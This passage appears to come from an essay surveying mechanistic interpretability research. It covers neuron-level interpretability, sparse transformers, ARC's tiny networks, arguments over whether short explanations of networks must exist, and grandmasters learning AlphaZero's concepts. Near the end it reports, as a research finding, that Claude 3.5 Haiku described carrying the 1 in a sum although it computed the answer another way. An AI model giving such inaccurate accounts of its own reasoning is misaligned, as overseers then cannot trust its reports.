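In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had gone in the wrong direction. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's later layers to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

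Cammarata also thinks that many apparent mixtures can be explained by how they developed. One language model unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative values separately. The essay is informal, and Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

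The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements. AI agents wrote descriptions of units in another Qwen model. Given a unit's description, a second AI model could tell passages the unit responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a unit responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a unit off and substituted values predicted from its description. For strong responses, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired.

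Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at what activates a unit or at what the unit adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection appears only in what the unit adds to the output, which in both cases is the name "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

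This helps researchers find features, but understanding the whole computation still means following a great many of them. For each piece of text, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the units they tested, which left 320 active per layer, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to follow even if their parts are clearer.

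### Training a network to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a language model with nearly all its weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has few connections. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In Python code, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The researchers found a small circuit in one of their models that chooses the correct closing mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one.

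A person can check each of those steps, and could have written the same procedure by hand. On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But sparse models need far more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. The method also produces a new, readable model rather than explaining one already in use.

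### A network with 432 weights

It is hard to tell how much an explanation of a network leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has proposed a strict way to determine this, and has tried it on networks so small that a failure to explain them couldn't be blamed on their size. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest.

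ARC's researchers judge an explanation by whether it lets them calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The calculation should be at least as precise as an estimate from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. For full understanding, they also require that the explanation not rely on more coincidences in the weights than training can account for.

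A network with 10 weights, which compares two numbers, passes. The researchers examined each of its six linear regions. The network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can go wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

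The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers simplified the analysis by using approximate symmetries between the network's parts, and think they "more-or-less" understand it. They used what they learned to write a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

They could not do the same for a network with 432 weights, 16 hidden units and an accuracy of 95.3%, which reads ten numbers. Part of it is quite clear. Whenever it reads a new number, unit 2 takes on the previous total of units 2 and 4. Unit 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that total, or zero if it does not. For the numbers 3, 7 and 5, this gives:

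| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The total is always the largest number so far. Three more units use it to compute the largest number with one particular position left out. This helps because leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum to 5, the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the other numbers doesn't change it. The researchers built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions, and it was 99% accurate. But it needed 22 hidden units, and they could not match most of the trained network's 16 hidden units to any of those 22. Most of the remaining 11 units in the trained network have strong connections to many other units, and small errors in the description add up as the units get more complicated.

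One reader has since found a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers seen so far, that closely fits the behaviour of four units, but called the account far from complete. Another found that removing almost any unit sharply lowered the accuracy, so the network relies on the unexplained parts too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a much higher standard for understanding a network than most researchers do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts its aim of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human kind that others seek. The account above might satisfy someone who only wants a rough idea of how the network finds the second-largest number, but it leaves out most of the hidden units, even though the task is simple.

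ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any examples. Their method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and works out, layer by layer, the average value of each unit, how the units' values vary together and how far those values depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes as accurate as running examples while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

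The method works less well in deeper networks, and training undermines the assumption it relies on. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve are small and follow a known pattern. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular complicated departures can matter a great deal. The program would need instructions on which ones to track. The learned procedure would show up in those departures, so the method's success with random weights does not yet explain any decision that a network has learned to make.

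In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu opened a contest to improve the method, again for networks with random weights, with at least $100,000 in prizes. They wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it remains difficult to produce good estimates for trained networks, even tiny ones. A week later, one of ARC's researchers admitted in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group did not fully understand how to identify learned structure and use it to improve an estimate in even one non-trivial case.

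## Must a short description exist? The argument from compression and the replies

When researchers fail to explain even a tiny trained network, they may have missed the right description, or no description may be short enough for a person to use. People who believe no such description exists often begin their argument with a task that everyone can do but nobody can write rules for.

### Hinton's pedestrian

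Hinton said that if simple rules could spot pedestrians, the task "would have been a solved problem ages ago". This assumes that people had looked for such rules, and they had, for decades. People had not looked for rules to tell a patient's sex from the retina, and researchers named several differences within a few years of learning that there was something to find. The harder people have searched for simple rules without success, the stronger the evidence that none exist, but a failed search can't prove it.

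The remark also leaves out methods that fall between a simple rule and a modern network. Dalal and Triggs' detector for people consists of a short recipe and 3,780 learned weights, which take up about 15 kilobytes. It is a tiny fraction of the size of today's large models, although it is not a simple rule, and learned features later beat hand-designed ones like its own.

Whether anyone can prove that no short description exists depends on what the description may contain. If it may contain only rules about single switches, the proof can be easy, as it was for parity. If it may be any computer program, there is a limit to what can be proved. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a given set of mathematical axioms cannot prove, for any particular object, that its shortest program exceeds a certain fixed length, even though the shortest programs for almost all objects do. The claim that a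 particular large network has no short description may therefore well be true but impossible to prove.

### From terabytes to a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's 2025 essay in AI Frontiers has a fuller argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. A model's abilities lie in its weights, which fill terabytes in the most advanced models.
2. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to work with, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
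3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, someone could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job, and the large one would have been unnecessary.
4. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases that fit no simple rule.
5. Much of the model's complexity is there to handle those cases, and they are often where the risks arise.

The first step gives the length of one description, and the shortest may be much shorter. A network with a thousand hidden units could still compute only XOR, which takes a few words to describe. A long description can also be easy to understand. A model that can name the capital of every country has to store the list in some form, and no short sentence can replace it. Anyone could understand any line in a terabyte of such facts, even though reading them all would take about 1,300 years without a break.

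The second step compares two unlike things. "A school bus with its lights flashing" is a short phrase because the reader already knows what a school bus looks like, whereas the weights have to include everything needed to recognize one. An explanation that relies on the reader's knowledge can mislead, because the reader's idea of a thing may differ from the network's. Someone told that a network recognizes cats would not expect it to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

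The third step is sometimes right that a large model is unnecessary. Three short rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS or a random forest. But short rules lost much accuracy on the forest dataset, so the step has to be checked for each task.

The evidence for the last two steps is better. For example, the rules that Gao, Huang and colleagues extracted from language models did worst at matching the models' mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who warns that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

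But a case left out of a summary may still have a short explanation. Tesla's car, for example, rolled through a stop sign because human drivers do. A model could have a million exceptions with a one-line reason for each. Nobody could read the whole list, but a person asking about one decision would need only one line. The compression argument is strong against the idea that a paragraph could describe everything a large model does, but much weaker against the idea that a paragraph could explain one behaviour.

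Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many units at once, as meteorologists study the weather without following each molecule, rather than concluding that networks are beyond description. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that running an AI agent is generally the most efficient way to predict it exactly, but that coarser models have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of how networks learn. They too would leave out detail on purpose, just as a map must leave out detail to be smaller than the world.

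### Most functions have no short description

A simple count seems to support the compression argument. Twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a function that assigns yes or no to each setting can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits. There are 2^1,048,576 such tables. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are fewer than 2^8,001 texts of a kilobyte or less. Even if each text described a different function, they would cover at most one function in 2^1,040,575, a number with more than 313,000 digits.

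Even if longer texts are allowed, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its own table. Parity is one of the exceptions.

Trained networks, however, are not random picks from all these functions. If the labels on photographs followed a random table, a million labelled examples would not help a network label the next photograph. Networks can memorize randomized data, but it gives them nothing to generalize. A network that does well on new photographs has therefore found some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define such structure as compressibility. An equation and the starting conditions, for example, can reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum, so nobody needs to store them all.

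A network is already a very short description compared with the full table. If each of the 784 pixels in the earlier digit network can take 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits, and the table needs a row for every image. The network replaces that table with about 27,600 numbers, or 110 kilobytes. The counting argument also applies to these numbers, since most ways of setting 27,600 weights have no one-paragraph description either. But training does not pick the weights at random, so the argument doesn't settle whether a trained network's function has such a description.

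ReLU networks even tend towards simple functions, according to research cited in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025). The paper's own analysis shows something similar in wide networks with random weights, where ordinary ReLUs make the values for different inputs more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from every ReLU's output brings its average to zero, and the similarity then fades from layer to layer. In a deep enough network of this kind, the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as they would be in a random table.

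### Must a coincidence have a reason?

A bias towards simplicity does not guarantee that any particular behaviour has an explanation. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a conjecture about when an explanation must exist. It concerns reversible circuits, which map different 3n-bit inputs to different 3n-bit outputs. The behaviour to be explained is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

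When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore produce about a thousand such outputs. A circuit that produces none would be an astonishing coincidence unless something about its structure explains it.

The conjecture is that a single, reasonably fast program could check proposed explanations, accepting at least one for every circuit with the property and none for 99% of random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest asking the same question about random networks with the shifted ReLU. If the conjecture is true, they write, that would be evidence that rare behaviours come with detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. Nobody had settled the conjecture when they wrote in October 2025.

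Even a proof would not guarantee an explanation that a person could read, because an explanation that a computer can check quickly may still run to millions of lines. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from the same research programme, recommends its methods partly because they could apply to properties with "no compact human-understandable explanation".

### Can one person hold all the detail?

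In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects that understanding why a safety method works will remain useful when models change.

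Gao's evidence is that circuits are getting smaller. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, and a person can often understand the result fully in a day. The comparison favours the new method, as Gao partly concedes, because that method uses the specially trained sparse models described earlier. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

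One reader replied that this is impossible because the world is very detailed, AI models take in much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Even if the person answered one question at a time and could look up the relevant parts of the model, being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, so the person would still have to account for all the detail. The reader had once hoped that arguments short of certainty would be enough, but networks make those difficult too, because some parts compensate for others and some work against the answer that the rest support.

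The reply is convincing about certainty but less so about understanding. No lawyer knows all of a country's law, yet lawyers can answer questions about it because the law is divided into subjects and they usually know which ones are irrelevant to a case. Researchers have to find out whether networks are divided in a similar way. The 432-weight network in AlgZoo is a discouraging example, because most of its unexplained units had strong connections to many others.

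### Counting length and errors together

If every explanation leaves something out, it helps to measure how much. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) do this with description length, adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers for 1,000 patients. Identifying one patient takes about 10 bits, so correcting each exception to a rule also takes about 10 bits. The lengths of the rules below are invented.

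| Explanation | Length | Exceptions | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short rule | 200 bits | 50 | 500 bits | 700 bits |
| Several rules | 500 bits | 10 | 100 bits | 600 bits |
| A complete set of rules | 900 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 900 bits |
| A list of all the answers | 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |

The middle option has the lowest total, but Gauderis and colleagues let the user decide how much error is tolerable, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. A user who accepts 5% error gets the single rule, and one who accepts none gets the complete set. This deals with part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry, because the rare cases are now counted. The user can also choose how to measure error, and so could give a dangerous exception more weight than a harmless one.

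Their standard is stricter than fidelity in that it requires an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the model does. A surrogate that only matches the final answers would fail.

The length of an explanation for a human reader is much harder to measure, since it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues instead measure the model's own structure, so that a computer can do the searching. But a shorter explanation is not always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

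### Concepts that people lack

People might also fail to follow a short explanation because they lack the concepts in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that matter to a machine's computation but that no amount of effort could translate for a human. If a network depends heavily on such concepts, interpretability can make only limited progress in explaining it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can understand deep learning systems "explanatory optimism". In the strong version, people can understand everything important about how a deep learning system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture that the field needs and don't argue that it is true.

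Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computers, any of which can imitate any other, and suggest that some minds might be able to explain any mind of a comparable class. But with enough paper and time, a person could imitate a network by doing every multiplication by hand, and get the right answer without learning why it is right. To make the conjecture useful, one would have to specify how short an explanation must be and what the reader can be expected to learn first. They leave the definitions to future work.

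### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess allows a direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. The match may be poorer in a network's deeper layers, which are closest to its choice of move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50–65%.

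In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. A candidate concept was a weighted sum of the network's internal values that separated the two.
2. They used example positions to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept only those it did not already know and could learn. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
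3. They kept the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games could.
4. They made chess puzzles from the remaining concepts and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

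| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before training and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and did the same on three. By chance alone, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. That is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned much less when trained on randomly chosen positions, but no grandmaster trained on such positions for comparison.

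In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king. It then brings the bishop back to that central square and later gives up its queen for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

Every step of that plan can be put into words, but it is harder to say what the plan has in common with the concept's other puzzles. The researchers suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully. The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn some concepts that originated in a machine. It does not show that anyone can state those concepts, and it cannot show how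 many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because the researchers selected the ones that were.

### Do people meet the standard?

Players who learn from examples may be unable to say what they have learned, and people may be just as unable to explain many everyday choices. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention drivers, who often can't say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. They conclude that a network of similar complexity is unlikely to have reasoning that anyone could fully explain. One could equally conclude that nobody gives a full explanation of their choices.

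In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

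Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own choices often give whatever reason would seem plausible to anyone. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much the same when it described carrying the 1 in a sum, though it had computed the answer another way.

Asking for the complete computation behind a network's decision holds it to a higher standard than people, since nobody asks a loan officer for a record of brain activity. There are reasons to be somewhat stricter with networks. One network can decide millions of cases, so a hidden flaw is repeated, and its mistakes may be harder to foresee than those of a person who sees the same things we do. A network is also easier to test, because a bank can rerun an application with only the postcode changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first version.

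That kind of test also works on people, if there are enough of them. Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings and found that they favoured the pair on the far right. This pattern can be stated in one line, but asking the shoppers would not have revealed it, because none of them could have supplied it.
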